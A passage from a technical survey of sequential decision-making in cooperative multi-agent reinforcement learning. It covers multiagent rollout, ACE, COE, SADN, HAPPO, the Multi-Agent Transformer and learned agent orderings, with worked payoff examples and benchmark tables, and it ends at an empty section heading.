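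This version always finds a team optimum, but the number of replies it needs again grows exponentially with the number of spiders. In every state, the tenth of ten spiders needs a reply to each of 5^9 = 1,953,125 combinations of earlier moves, while one-at-a-time rollout needs only that spider's base-policy move. A neural network could approximate the replies, but when Bertsekas described the method in 2021, no one had tested such a version on a difficult problem.

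A base policy can also make one agent's action depend on another's. In the two-by-two game, suppose agent 2's rule is to copy agent 1. Both agents still begin by playing 0, but when agent 1 simulates playing 1, agent 2 also plays 1 and the cost is 0. One-at-a-time rollout therefore finds the team optimum immediately. Bertsekas allows base policies of this kind, which can encode knowledge of how the agents should respond to one another.

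### Robots that repair a network

In *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP*, Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues (2020) tested one-at-a-time rollout on teams of 4, 8 and 10 simulated repair robots. The robots move through a network of 32 locations, each with one of five damage levels. A location at the worst level adds a penalty of 100 per time step, and an undamaged location adds none. Each robot sees the damage only at its own location, but the team pools its observations into a shared belief, the probability of each damage level at each location.

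Under the base policy, a robot repairs its current location if it is damaged, and otherwise moves toward the nearest damaged one. This often sends several robots to the same place, whereas with rollout they split up. The table gives average costs over 1,000 random starting states.

| | 4 robots | 8 robots | 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 3,277 | 5,347 | 4,667 |
| Standard rollout | 1,879 | too many joint actions | too many joint actions |
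| One at a time, all earlier choices shared | 1,925 | 992 | 799 |
| Choices shared only within two steps on the network | 2,038 | 1,010 | 813 |
| Earlier choices predicted by a neural network | 2,635 | 1,712 | 1,533 |
| Every robot expects the others to follow the base policy | 3,187 | 2,513 | 2,487 |

With four robots, the one-at-a-time version's cost was only 2.4% higher than standard rollout's, although it compared at most 20 options instead of 625. With ten robots, it cut the base policy's cost by 83%. The four-robot test used an easier version of the task, in which repaired locations stay repaired, and gave future costs more weight, so its costs are not comparable with those for larger teams.

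The last three rows show how much the robots gain from knowing one another's choices. Ten robots that shared none of their choices had about three times the cost of robots that shared all of them. Predicting the other robots' choices closed part of the gap. Sharing choices only with nearby robots closed almost all of it, probably because robots far apart rarely compete for the same repair. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that sharing only with nearby robots may not work if robots have to coordinate with distant ones.

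The robots in all these tests still shared their belief about the damage. In another test, ten robots could reach a central server only some of the time, and when disconnected, each had only its own observations. With a connection in 80% of time steps, their cost rose from 799 to 960 if disconnected robots kept planning, and to 921 if they followed the base policy. With a connection in 40% of time steps, the cost was 1,265 with planning and 1,399 with the base policy. Planning with outdated information is therefore sometimes, but not always, worse than following a simple rule.

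Bhattacharya and colleagues also compared rollout with other methods on the four-robot task. POMCP, a tree-search planner, did better than the base policy but worse than rollout, and it couldn't handle larger teams. DESPOT, a similar planner, failed even with four robots when given one second per time step. MADDPG, a policy-gradient method, had a cost of 5,520, which was worse than the base policy's.

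Bhattacharya and colleagues found that choosing a good order for the robots brought a modest but consistent improvement. The planner can try every robot in first place, keep the one whose best action gives the lowest cost, and then fill the remaining places in the same way. For ten robots, this takes 55 small searches instead of 10. The team also repeated the whole procedure as approximate policy iteration, training a neural network on 500,000 examples in each round, and costs continued to fall for several rounds.

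### Warehouse robots

Emanuelsson, Penacho Riveiros and colleagues (2022), in *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning*, used much larger teams of between 100 and 200 simulated robots, which delivered 1,183 items in a warehouse of 47 by 115 squares. The number of joint moves for 200 robots has 140 digits, but choosing moves one robot at a time requires comparing at most 1,000 options.

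The base policy sends each robot along its shortest path and ignores the others, so it often leads to collisions. A second base policy follows the same paths but makes the robots wait for different lengths of time. The planner uses whichever policy has the lower simulated cost, and a very large penalty for collisions makes the robots avoid one another. If the chosen moves would still cause an immediate collision, the planner shuffles the robots' order and tries again. It needed fewer than two reshuffles on average.

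The robots completed every delivery without a collision in all 200 tests for each team size. Emanuelsson and colleagues compared rollout with cooperative A*, which plans the robots' complete paths one at a time and treats earlier paths as obstacles. With 200 robots, cooperative A* succeeded in about 60% of tests. When it succeeded, its average cost was lower than rollout's.

Choosing moves for the whole team took as little as 50 milliseconds on average, on one thread of an Apple M1 processor. Calculating the shortest paths in advance cut computing time by about 20%. Cooperative A* was slightly faster with more than 160 robots. In another 50 tests, up to 20% of the robots broke down during the task. The others drove around them and took over their deliveries without retraining, because the planner treated a broken robot as one whose only move is to stay still.

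### Taxis, deliveries and hospital requests

Newer work applies rollout to services where requests keep arriving. *Pro-Routing* (2025) plans for vehicles that can carry several requests at once and treats the requests, rather than the vehicles, as the agents. It sorts new requests by desired pickup time and assigns them one by one. For each assignment, it keeps the earlier ones fixed and uses the base policy for the later ones. The number of assignment decisions therefore depends on how many requests arrive, not on the size of the fleet.

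Rollout also depends on how well the simulator predicts future requests. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (Garces, Castro and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with real nursing requests from a Boston hospital. The simulated team has different types of robots, and not every robot can handle every request. The planner simulates possible future requests to decide whether a robot should take a job now or wait for one that may be more urgent. If recent forecasts were wrong, it gives predicted requests less weight and can reassign jobs that no robot has started.

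Each decision here is a change to the whole schedule, and there are too many possible schedules to compare them all, so Garces and colleagues simulate only a shortlist of promising changes. Their method completed nearly all requests, with shorter waits than four simpler methods, including one that always chose the best immediate assignment. The improvement was greatest for the longest waits.

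## Q-learning and exploration on the tree of actions in ACE and COE

In Q-learning on the action tree, the agents learn the value of each choice from experience, so they need neither the simulator nor the base policy that one-at-a-time rollout requires. The first agent's values account for the best replies of the agents that choose after it. *ACE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a deep Q-learning method on this idea. COE uses the tree only to decide which combinations of actions to try during training.

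### Learning from the successors' replies

With three agents, each step of experience moves three estimates toward new targets:

Q₃(s, a₁, a₂, a₃) ← r + γ max Q₁(s′, a₁′)

Q₂(s, a₁, a₂) ← max Q₃(s, a₁, a₂, a₃)

Q₁(s, a₁) ← max Q₂(s, a₁, a₂)

Each maximum runs over the actions of the agent that chooses next. Only the last agent's target contains the reward. Agent 2 learns from the value of agent 3's best reply, and agent 1 learns from the value of agent 2's.

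In the climbing game, agent A's three actions get values of 11, 7 and 6, so A picks the action that leads to the team optimum. Claus and Boutilier's optimistic agents gave their actions the same values, but they chose separately and could aim for different optima. In ACE, the second agent sees the first one's choice, so it can make the reply the first agent counted on. ACE also averages random rewards before taking a maximum, so unlike Distributed Q-learning, it doesn't overvalue an action that only occasionally gives a high reward.

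The formula from Li, Liu and colleagues also multiplies by γ at every link between agents. Three agents therefore discount each time step by γ³, and ten agents by γ¹⁰. With their γ of 0.99, these factors are about 0.97 and 0.90, so larger teams give less weight to distant rewards. Ye and colleagues avoided this effect by using γ^(1/n) for each small step.

### One network for all the intermediate states

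ACE replaces the table with a neural network that takes an intermediate state and returns one value. To choose an action, an agent adds each of its options separately to the choices made so far and picks the one that leads to the highest value.

ACE processes the state once, rather than again for every option, which would be slow. It turns every unit on the map into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the unit. Each action has embeddings too, and the network adds them to those of the units involved, so an attack changes the embeddings of both the attacker and its target. If two marines have already chosen to shoot the same enemy, the third marine's values can reflect both attacks, and it can learn to shoot someone else. When Li, Liu and colleagues removed the part that changes the target's embedding, performance fell on two StarCraft maps but stayed well above QMIX's, so most of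 ACE's advantage over QMIX on those maps didn't depend on this feature.

### Spiders, StarCraft and football

The smallest test was a harder version of the spiders-and-fly problem. Two spiders chase a fly that avoids the squares next to them, so they have to trap it in a corner. The table shows how many more steps each method took than the best possible policy, and how much experience it needed before the spiders caught the fly within ten steps every time.

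| | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps, 5×5 grid | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Extra steps, 7×7 grid | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Samples needed, 5×5 grid | 190,000 | 190,000 | 170,000 | 90,000 |
| Samples needed, 7×7 grid | 1,970,000 | 1,810,000 | 1,680,000 | 1,010,000 |

Li, Liu and colleagues then tested ACE on eight SMAC maps, four "hard" and four "super hard", with five training runs on each. Its median win rate reached 100% on almost all of them, including 5m_vs_6m, where five marines fight six, and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where eight units fight nine. A carefully tuned QMIX and a version of MAPPO with added noise learned more slowly and ended with lower win rates.

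ACE's agents act on everything any unit on the team can see, while the other two methods normally use each unit's own view. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore ran the other methods with and without shared observations, and ACE beat both versions. Sharing observations sometimes made the other methods worse, so the extra information alone probably doesn't explain ACE's lead. In Fu and colleagues' tests, independent PPO policies had already won every battle on corridor, one of the eight maps, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a map requires agents to choose in order.

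Li, Liu and colleagues tested ACE in two attacking scenarios in Google Research Football: three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, and the difficult counterattack. They compared it with versions of QMIX and QPLEX that encourage teammates to behave differently from one another. They report that ACE's sample efficiency was up to 500% higher and that its lead was larger than in StarCraft. They give the win rates only as curves averaged over five runs.

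A team trained on 5m_vs_6m could also play maps with more or fewer marines without further training. It won 40% of battles with eight marines against nine, and lost many of the others because all eight shot at the same enemy. Five marines are enough to kill an enemy at once, so eight should split their fire between two targets.

For teams that can't communicate while acting, Li, Liu and colleagues train a separate value network for each agent's own observations. Its target is the value of each of the agent's actions when the other agents play their parts of the joint action ACE chose. In the climbing game, agent A would learn 11, −30 and 0 for its three actions, because B plays b0. On the two maps tested, these independent agents did nearly as well as the sequential team.

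### Feedback through policy gradients

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Backpropagation Through Agents*, apply the same idea to policies instead of values. They argue that earlier sequential policy-gradient methods let agents see their predecessors' actions but gave the predecessors no feedback from their successors. For two agents, the expected return from a state is

J = Σ π₁(a₁ | s) Σ π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) Q(s, a₁, a₂)

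where the first sum runs over agent 1's actions and the second over agent 2's. Their gradient for agent 1 has two terms. The "own learning" term changes the probabilities of agent 1's actions according to the returns that follow. The "peer learning" term measures how a small change in a₁ would change agent 2's policy, and passes the result back to agent 1.

Computing the second term requires differentiating through the action. For continuous actions, the method expresses a₁ as a function of agent 1's parameters and random noise, so that a small change in the parameters produces a small change in a₁. For discrete actions, it uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the discrete choice with a smooth approximation. The agents update in order from last to first.

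The own-learning term already includes the successors' replies through the returns that weight it, which depend on what agent 2 did. Agent 1's parameters appear only in π₁ in the formula above, so differentiating π₁ gives the exact gradient. The peer-learning term is therefore better understood as an extra learning signal than as a missing part of the gradient. Li, Zhao and colleagues compare it to an auxiliary reward.

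They combined the method with PPO to make BPPO, which was the only method to reach a team optimum in both the climbing game and the penalty game with p = −100. MAPPO, HAPPO and a sequential version of MAPPO did not. But the sequential MAPPO also found the optimum once its network converted the predecessors' actions into longer lists of numbers. Its earlier failure therefore came at least partly from how it represented the actions, not from a lack of feedback.

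The extra signal seems to help most when many agents have to move together. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, BPPO performed about as well as the others on most tasks but far better when six agents each controlled one joint of a running cheetah or a walker. The sequential MAPPO had a negative return on the cheetah. In SMACv2, BPPO's test win rates matched or slightly exceeded those of the best alternative on all nine maps. In a full football game with five players per side, every method had a negative return, but only BPPO was still improving.

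### Counting what followed the same choices

ACE and BPPO improve what agents learn from the combinations they try, but the team still has to try the right ones. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the action tree to guide that search. Their method, COE, adapts a rule from game-playing programs called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). At each node of a search tree, UCT takes the branch with the highest score

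B = X + c √(2 ln p / m)

where X is the average reward from past visits to the branch, m is the number of those visits, p is the number of visits to the node above it, and c sets how strongly to favour exploration. A rarely tried branch gets a large bonus, which shrinks as visits accumulate.

In COE, each agent is one level of the tree. During training, agent i chooses the action with the highest value of

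Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + c √( 2 ln N(s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) / N(s, a₁, …, aᵢ) )

N counts how often the team has made these choices in state s. The bonus for an action therefore depends on how often the agent has taken it in that state after its predecessors chose the same actions, not on how often the agent has taken it overall.

Suppose two agents have been in a state 100 times. Agent 1 chooses between A and B, and agent 2 between X and Y.

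| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

With c = 1, agent 1's bonus is √(2 ln 100 / 80) = 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B. If agent 1 plays A, agent 2 gets a bonus of 0.47 for either action. If agent 1 plays B, agent 2's bonus is 0.56 for X and √(2 ln 20 / 1) = 2.45 for Y, so agent 2 will try Y unless its estimated value for X exceeds its estimate for Y by more than 1.89.

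This gap would nearly disappear if the counts ignored agent 1's choice. Agent 2 has played X 59 times and Y 41 times in total, so its bonuses would be 0.40 and 0.47. Independent counts may not even show that the team has never tried some combinations. If two agents alternate between (A, X) and (B, Y), each uses both its actions equally often, but they never play (A, Y) or (B, X).

### Hashed counts and independent values

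Exact counts are of little use in a large or continuous task, because the team may never return to the same state. COE therefore uses SimHash to group similar states. SimHash multiplies the numbers that describe a state by random weights, adds the products, and keeps only the sign of the sum. With 16 such sums, every state falls into one of 65,536 groups. Using more sums distinguishes more states but spreads the visits over more groups.

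COE stores one count for each pair of state group and complete joint action. The counts higher in the tree are sums of these, just as the 20 in the table is 19 + 1. There could be k^n counts per group, but each training step adds at most one new count, so a run of four million steps can't create more than four million. Zhao and colleagues still name memory as a limitation and suggest replacing the stored counts with a network that estimates them.

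The bonus depends on the predecessors' actions, but the value Qᵢ doesn't. Each agent's network uses only that agent's history, and COE trains these networks together with QMIX. The counts require the full state and the other agents' choices, which are available during training but often not afterwards. After training, the team drops the bonus and each agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ. No agent has to imitate a sequential policy, because the values never depended on one. But COE keeps QMIX's limits, so better exploration won't help if QMIX can't represent the right choice.

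During training, COE also adds bonuses to the reward and to the estimated value of the next step. Without these additions, the bonus for a new action could fade before the network had learned much from trying it, because neural networks change their estimates slowly. The additions also let the values reflect uncertainty about later agents and later time steps.

### Tests of conditional counts

Zhao and colleagues tested COE on nine tasks, with four million training steps and five runs each. Six had sparse rewards, which makes exploration difficult. In the four foraging tasks, agents can collect a food item only if their combined levels are at least as high as the item's level. In Sparse Tag and Sparse Spread, agents move around a two-dimensional plane and earn a reward only when they complete the task together.

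The table compares COE with plain QMIX, EMC, and a version of COE that counts each agent's actions separately. EMC rewards agents for reaching situations where their value predictions are poor. The figures are returns averaged over all of training, so they reflect both how fast a team learned and how well it performed by the end. The last row is a win rate.

| | QMIX | EMC | Separate counts | COE |
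|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 10×10, 3 agents, 3 items | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Foraging, 15×15, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Foraging, 15×15, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Foraging, 15×15, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Sparse Tag | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Sparse Spread | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 13% | 8% | 19% | 45% |

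COE had the highest average in every row, but the confidence intervals for COE and separate counts overlap in most rows. The clearest difference is in the foraging task with four agents and three items. COE offered no advantage in the two easiest tasks. In a StarCraft battle of two units against one, COE won 79% of battles and QMIX won 83%.

In these tests, making the counts depend on predecessors' actions mattered more than making the values depend on them too. Conditioning the values helped in some tasks and hurt in others, including three of the four foraging tasks when the agents trained with QMIX.

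A simpler game led to the same conclusion. Eight agents with three actions each have 6,561 joint actions. One joint action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the others give the same reward with a lower probability of 0, 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the version. Over 50 runs, agents with conditional counts found the best joint action quickly, whether or not their value estimates were also conditional. Agents with separate counts were much less reliable. But when the other joint actions never give a reward, any method needs at least 3,281 trials on average to get its first reward.

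### Errors that pass along the chain

Lu, Xue and colleagues (2025) object in *Sequential Multi-Agent Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* that ACE trains each agent on its successor's estimate, so one agent's mistake can spread to all its predecessors. Suppose agent 3's best reply to a pair of actions is worth 10, but its network values it at 4. Agent 2 learns a value of 4 for its action in that pair, and agent 1 may choose a different action worth 6. The team then rarely returns to the better branch, so agent 3 has little chance to correct its mistake.

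Errors can grow larger in longer chains. If every update overestimates by e, the estimate for the first of ten agents can be too high by 10e within a single time step. With a discount of γ = 0.95 applied once per time step, the total error over all future steps can reach 200e, compared with 20e for a single joint table. Single-agent Q-learning has a similar problem in long tasks. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) notes that updating one step at a time takes many updates to carry a reward back to earlier choices, which lets errors accumulate.

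Lu and colleagues study programs that adjust an optimisation algorithm's settings while it runs, with one agent for each setting. In their artificial test, five or ten settings must each follow a changing curve, and every choice affects how steep the next agent's curve is. The reward multiplies the agents' accuracies, so one poor choice lowers it for the whole team. ACE's performance declined clearly when the curves were new in every episode. It also dropped when one or two agents' choices were made random to simulate agents that fail to learn.

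### Training on one shared error

To avoid the chain, Lu and colleagues have each agent learn an advantage instead of a full value. Agent i's advantage is the amount by which its action changes the team's expected return, given its predecessors' actions and assuming that its successors follow their policies. These changes add up to the advantage of the whole joint action:

A(s, a) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

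In the climbing game, the best possible return is 11. If agent A plays a1, the best return B can then achieve is 7, so A's advantage is −4. If B replies with b0, the return falls from 7 to −30, so B's advantage is −37. The two advantages sum to −41, the difference between the final return of −30 and the best possible return of 11.

The SADN method trains the sum toward r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V comes from a separate network. All the agents learn from the same error at the same time, so none has to wait for another's estimate to improve. The sum resembles VDN's, but it can represent any table of payoffs because each term can depend on earlier actions.

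Lu and colleagues prove that the agents reach the best joint action if they act in order and each chooses the action with the highest advantage. The proof applies to the true advantages, but the sum of the advantages alone doesn't determine them. In the climbing game, one could add 5 to A's score for a1 and subtract 5 from each of B's scores after a1. Every sum would stay correct, but A would choose a1, and the team would earn 7 instead of 11.

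SADN did better than ACE in the artificial tests, including those with random agents. It also did better overall when four agents tuned four settings of MOEA/D, an evolutionary algorithm that searches for good compromises between several goals. The table shows the average rank of four of the nine methods compared, over eight families of problems with 6, 9 or 12 variables each.

| | 6 variables | 9 variables | 12 variables |
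|---|---|---|---|
| SADN | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ACE | 3.625 | 4.75 | 3.875 |
| MAPPO | 2 | 3.125 | 3.625 |
| VDN | 5.75 | 4.75 | 3.5 |

MAPPO, whose agents don't see one another's choices, ranked ahead of ACE at all three sizes. ACE did clearly better than SADN on one problem family, DTLZ4, with 9 or 12 variables. Neither method had trained on that family. Reversing the agents' order made ACE worse in all 24 tests, although shuffling the order had made little difference in StarCraft.

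These results don't isolate chain length as the cause. The MOEA/D team has only four agents, while ACE won every battle with a chain of eight in 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The tasks also differ in how much their rewards and problem instances vary, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this variety disrupts ACE's updates. SADN also trained slightly faster with ten agents, taking about four and a half hours compared with five for ACE.

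## The Multi-Agent Transformer and policies that generate actions in order

SADN trains a sum of advantages, one per agent, to match the advantage of the joint action. That sum is an instance of the multi-agent advantage decomposition, an identity that holds for any joint policy and any order of the agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) uses this identity to motivate the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), a neural network that generates the agents' actions one after another, as a language model generates words.

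### The advantage decomposition

Suppose a team follows some joint policy and its agents have an order. Let Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ) be the expected return if the first m agents take these actions now, while the remaining agents follow the policy, as does the whole team in later time steps. With no actions fixed, this is the value of the state, V(s). With all n fixed, it is the joint action value Q(s, a). Agent m's advantage is the difference its own action makes:

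Aₘ(s, a₁, …, aₘ) = Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ) − Q(s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

According to the decomposition, these advantages add up to the advantage of the joint action, Q(s, a) − V(s). The proof takes one line. For three agents, the sum is

[Q(s, a₁) − V(s)] + [Q(s, a₁, a₂) − Q(s, a₁)] + [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₁, a₂)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For any number of agents, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only Q(s, a) and V(s) remain.

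The order in which agents choose their actions changes how the joint advantage is divided between them, but not the total. In the climbing game, two agents that choose at random average a payoff of −3.44. The pair (a2, b1) is worth 6, so its joint advantage is 9.44. If A chooses first, A's advantage is 7.11 and B's is 2.33. If B chooses first, B's advantage is −2.22 and A's is 11.67.

If each agent in turn picks an action with an advantage of at least zero, given its predecessors' choices, the joint action also has an advantage of at least zero. Such an action always exists, because an agent's advantages average to zero under its current policy. With n·k comparisons, the team can therefore find a joint action at least as good as its current average. If it does this in every state, the new policy is no worse than the old one. Bertsekas's proof for one-at-a-time rollout follows the same steps,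 with the base policy in place of the current one.

Agents that choose this way may not find the best joint action. Wen and colleagues describe maximising each agent's own advantage as equivalent to maximising the joint advantage, but the climbing game is a counterexample. When both agents start by acting at random and A goes first, A's best choice is a2 and B's best reply is b1, for a joint advantage of 9.44. The team optimum, (a0, b0), has a joint advantage of 14.44, but A's own advantage from a0 is −2.89, so A doesn't choose it.

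A second round can correct this if B has learned its best reply to each of A's actions, as in ACE. If B's policy doesn't depend on A's action, the two agents end up at (a1, b1), worth 7, as Claus and Boutilier's learners do.

### Learning in order but acting at once

HATRPO and HAPPO, which came before MAT, use the decomposition only for training. The agents update their policies in order, but they act at the same time with independent policies and don't need to see one another's choices.

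Updating in order prevents the problem in Bertsekas's example, where both agents switched at once and their changes cancelled each other. In the game that rewards different actions, if both agents play action 1 and agent 1 updates first, it switches to another action. Agent 2 then evaluates its options against agent 1's new policy and keeps playing action 1.

For each update, HAPPO puts the agents in a random order. The recorded experience comes from the old policies, so each agent reweights it to reflect the changes earlier agents have just made. If agent 1 has raised the probability of an action from 0.20 to 0.24, agent 2 gives rounds with that action 1.2 times their original weight. HATRPO limits how far each policy can move in one update, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. HAPPO uses PPO's clipping instead.

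In theory, with exact advantages and small enough policy changes, the team's return never falls between updates. If the order of the agents keeps changing at random, the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. With a shared reward, this means only that no agent can raise the return by changing its policy alone. The team can therefore settle on a suboptimal joint action, such as the pair worth 7 in the climbing game.

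HAPPO also gives each agent its own policy network, while MAPPO usually trains one network for the whole team. A shared network can seriously limit the team if it receives the same input for every agent. Suppose ten agents have two actions each and earn a reward only if the first five play 0 and the last five play 1. If the agents have identical policies, their chance of success is at most 1 in 1,024, reached when each agent plays 0 or 1 with equal probability. Adding the agent's identity to the input removes this limit.

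### How the Multi-Agent Transformer generates a joint action

A transformer is a neural network built around attention, the learned weighting of inputs that T-PPO also uses. Its original use was translation, where an encoder processes a sentence in one language and a decoder produces the translation word by word. MAT treats the agents' observations as the original sentence and their actions as the translation. It chooses a joint action like this:

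1. The encoder takes all the agents' observations, each labelled with the agent's identity, and turns them into one list of numbers per agent. Attention lets each list reflect what the other agents observe.
2. The decoder receives these lists and a start symbol, and outputs a probability for each of agent 1's actions. The program draws one action from these probabilities.
3. The decoder receives agent 1's action as well and outputs probabilities for agent 2. This continues until every agent has an action.
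4. All the agents carry out their actions at the same time.

During training, the decoder can compute all n sets of probabilities in one pass, because the recorded experience already contains the actions. When it computes the probabilities for agent 4, a mask leaves only the start symbol and the actions of agents 1 to 3, so that the network can't copy agent 4's recorded action. HAPPO has to update its agents one after another, so MAT trains faster when there are many agents.

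The encoder also serves as the critic. It estimates the value of the current situation from each agent's list, and MAT averages these estimates to calculate the team's advantage Â. The decoder learns with PPO. For agent m, the ratio of new to old probability is

rₘ = π_new(aₘ | o, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁) / π_old(aₘ | o, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

where o stands for the encoded observations. Training maximises the average, over all agents and time steps, of

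min( rₘ Â, clip(rₘ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

Every agent learns from the same Â, so MAT never computes the separate advantages in the decomposition. At the start of an update, this doesn't change the average direction of learning, because the predecessors' share of Â doesn't depend on agent m's choice and the successors' shares average to zero. But the other agents' shares add noise, which tends to grow with the size of the team.

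JointPPO, a later method with a similar network, applies PPO to the probability of the whole joint action instead. The joint ratio is the product of all the agents' ratios. If ten agents each raise the probability of their action by 2%, the joint ratio is 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22. That is outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, although each agent's own ratio of 1.02 is well inside it.

Wen and colleagues argue that MAT inherits HAPPO's guarantee of steady improvement, because each agent's ratio depends on its predecessors' new actions. That argument requires exact advantages and a strict limit on how far each policy moves. But MAT estimates advantages from samples, clipping doesn't strictly limit the change, and all the agents share one decoder, so an update for one agent also changes the others' policies. MAT's good results are therefore better evidence of steady learning than the theorem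 is.

### MAT's results and later comparisons

On SMAC, Wen and colleagues compared MAT with earlier methods and with MAT-Dec, which keeps MAT's encoder as a critic but gives the agents independent policies. The table shows win rates on seven of the 15 maps and the average over all 15.

| | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO | HAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 100% | 100% | 72.5% | 90.0% | 84.3% |
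| 5m_vs_6m | 90.6% | 83.1% | 88.2% | 73.8% | 75.8% |
| 25m | 100% | 86.9% | 100% | 0.6% | 90.2% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 100% | 95.3% | 93.1% | 0% | 39.2% |
| MMM2 | 93.8% | 91.2% | 81.8% | 0.3% | 88.3% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 98.8% | 93.8% | 88.4% | 0% | 9.7% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 96.5% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 82.8% | 68.8% |
| Average, 15 maps | 98.6% | 94.8% | 92.7% | 64.6% | 80.7% |

HAPPO failed on 25m because it trains a separate network for each of the 25 marines. The marines are interchangeable, so a shared network learns from 25 times as many examples as each of HAPPO's. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where a foot and a thigh need different policies, HAPPO did better than MAPPO. MAT did better than both in almost all tasks, including football scenarios with two to four agents and tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands.

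The four-point gap between MAT and MAT-Dec reflects more than choosing in order, because MAT's agents also act on the whole team's observations, while MAT-Dec's agents act independently. A closer test kept the encoder and removed the decoder, so the network chose all actions at once. This version did worse than the full network, as did one with only a decoder and one with an older recurrent network in place of the transformer. In another test, labelling observations with the agent's identity worked much better than labelling them with its place in the order, and using both labels did not improve results further.

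MAT could also reuse what it had learned when moved to new maps. Wen and colleagues trained it on eight SMAC maps and then moved it to six others. Without further training, it won every battle on 8m, an easy map, but almost none on the rest. After further training with 10% of the full budget, it won 71% of battles on 27m_vs_30m and 63% on MMM2. MAPPO, trained the same way, won 27% and 36%, and a MAT trained from scratch on that 10% alone won almost no battles on either map. On 5m_vs_6m, MAPPO won 22% and MAT 19%.

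Later experiments suggest that the other methods' scores depend heavily on how researchers set them up. *PMAT*, a 2025 study of agent ordering by Hu, Wen and colleagues, repeated the comparison on two maps. On 10m_vs_11m, MAPPO fell from 96.3% in the original test to 75.0% in the new one, while HAPPO rose from 77.5% to 93.1%. Both tests ran for five million steps. On MMM2, HAPPO rose from 0.3% to 61.9% with half as much training as in the original test. MAT still beat both methods on each map, scoring 97.5% on 10m_vs_11m and 75.0% on MMM2.

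### Why the order affects learning

Any order can represent every joint policy, but some orders make a good policy easier to find. In the following game, agent A chooses the row and agent B chooses the column.

| | b0 | b1 | b2 | Average for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| a1 | −20 | 5 | 2 | −4.33 |
| a2 | −20 | 2 | 5 | −4.33 |
| Average for B | −9.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | |

Suppose both agents begin by choosing actions at random. If A goes first, a0 has the best average reward, and B soon learns to answer it with b0, for a reward of 12. If B goes first, b0 looks terrible, so B chooses b1 or b2 and the team gets 5. B could still discover that b0 can yield 12, but only after A has learned to answer it with a0, and A gets less practice at this the more B avoids b0.

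*Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in a similar game with MAPPO agents. The team reached the optimum when A went first, but often got stuck at a worse outcome when B went first or when both chose at once. A policy that learned which agent should go first did better than the last two.

When agents have private observations, the order in which they act can limit even the best policy. In the earlier example, two agents must name the side of a coin that only agent 1 can see. They always succeed if agent 1 goes first, but only half the time if agent 2 does, because agent 2 has to guess. MAT avoids this problem because its encoder pools all the observations before any agent chooses an action.

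### Learning the order

PMAT extends MAT by learning the order in which to generate agents' actions. It uses a small network to give each agent a score, z, based on its encoded observation. This avoids trying every order, which is impractical for all but small teams, since ten agents have 3,628,800 possible orders.

PMAT draws a random order of agents during training, using a method called Plackett–Luce sampling. It picks the first agent with probability proportional to e^z, where z is the agent's score, then picks the second in the same way from the remaining agents, and so on. If three agents have e^z weights of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of picking them in that order is 3/6 · 2/3 = 1/3, and the probability of the reverse order is 1/6 · 2/5 = 1/15. A small change in a score changes these probabilities slightly. Sorting the agents by score would be simpler, but a small change in a score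 would then usually have no effect on the order, leaving the network nothing to learn from, and would occasionally swap two agents abruptly.

The scoring network learns with PPO, which makes an order more likely if the joint action that followed had a positive advantage. This signal is noisy, since a good result may come from the order or from lucky actions. After training, PMAT always ranks the agents from highest to lowest score.

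| | PMAT | MAT | MAPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 10m_vs_11m | 99.4% | 97.5% | 75.0% | 93.1% |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| Football, pass and shoot (score) | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.890 |
| Football, easy counterattack (score) | 0.899 | 0.780 | 0.588 | 0.533 |

The learned order helped more on MMM2, which has several unit types, than on 10m_vs_11m, where all units are alike. PMAT sometimes learned more slowly at first, because it had another network to train. Hu and colleagues tested MAT with a completely random order, which did worse than PMAT in all four tasks they show and gave widely varying results in the easy counterattack. Random orders are part of the argument that MAT reaches a Nash equilibrium, but they require the decoder to learn every agent's policy for many sets of predecessors.

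### Negotiating the order

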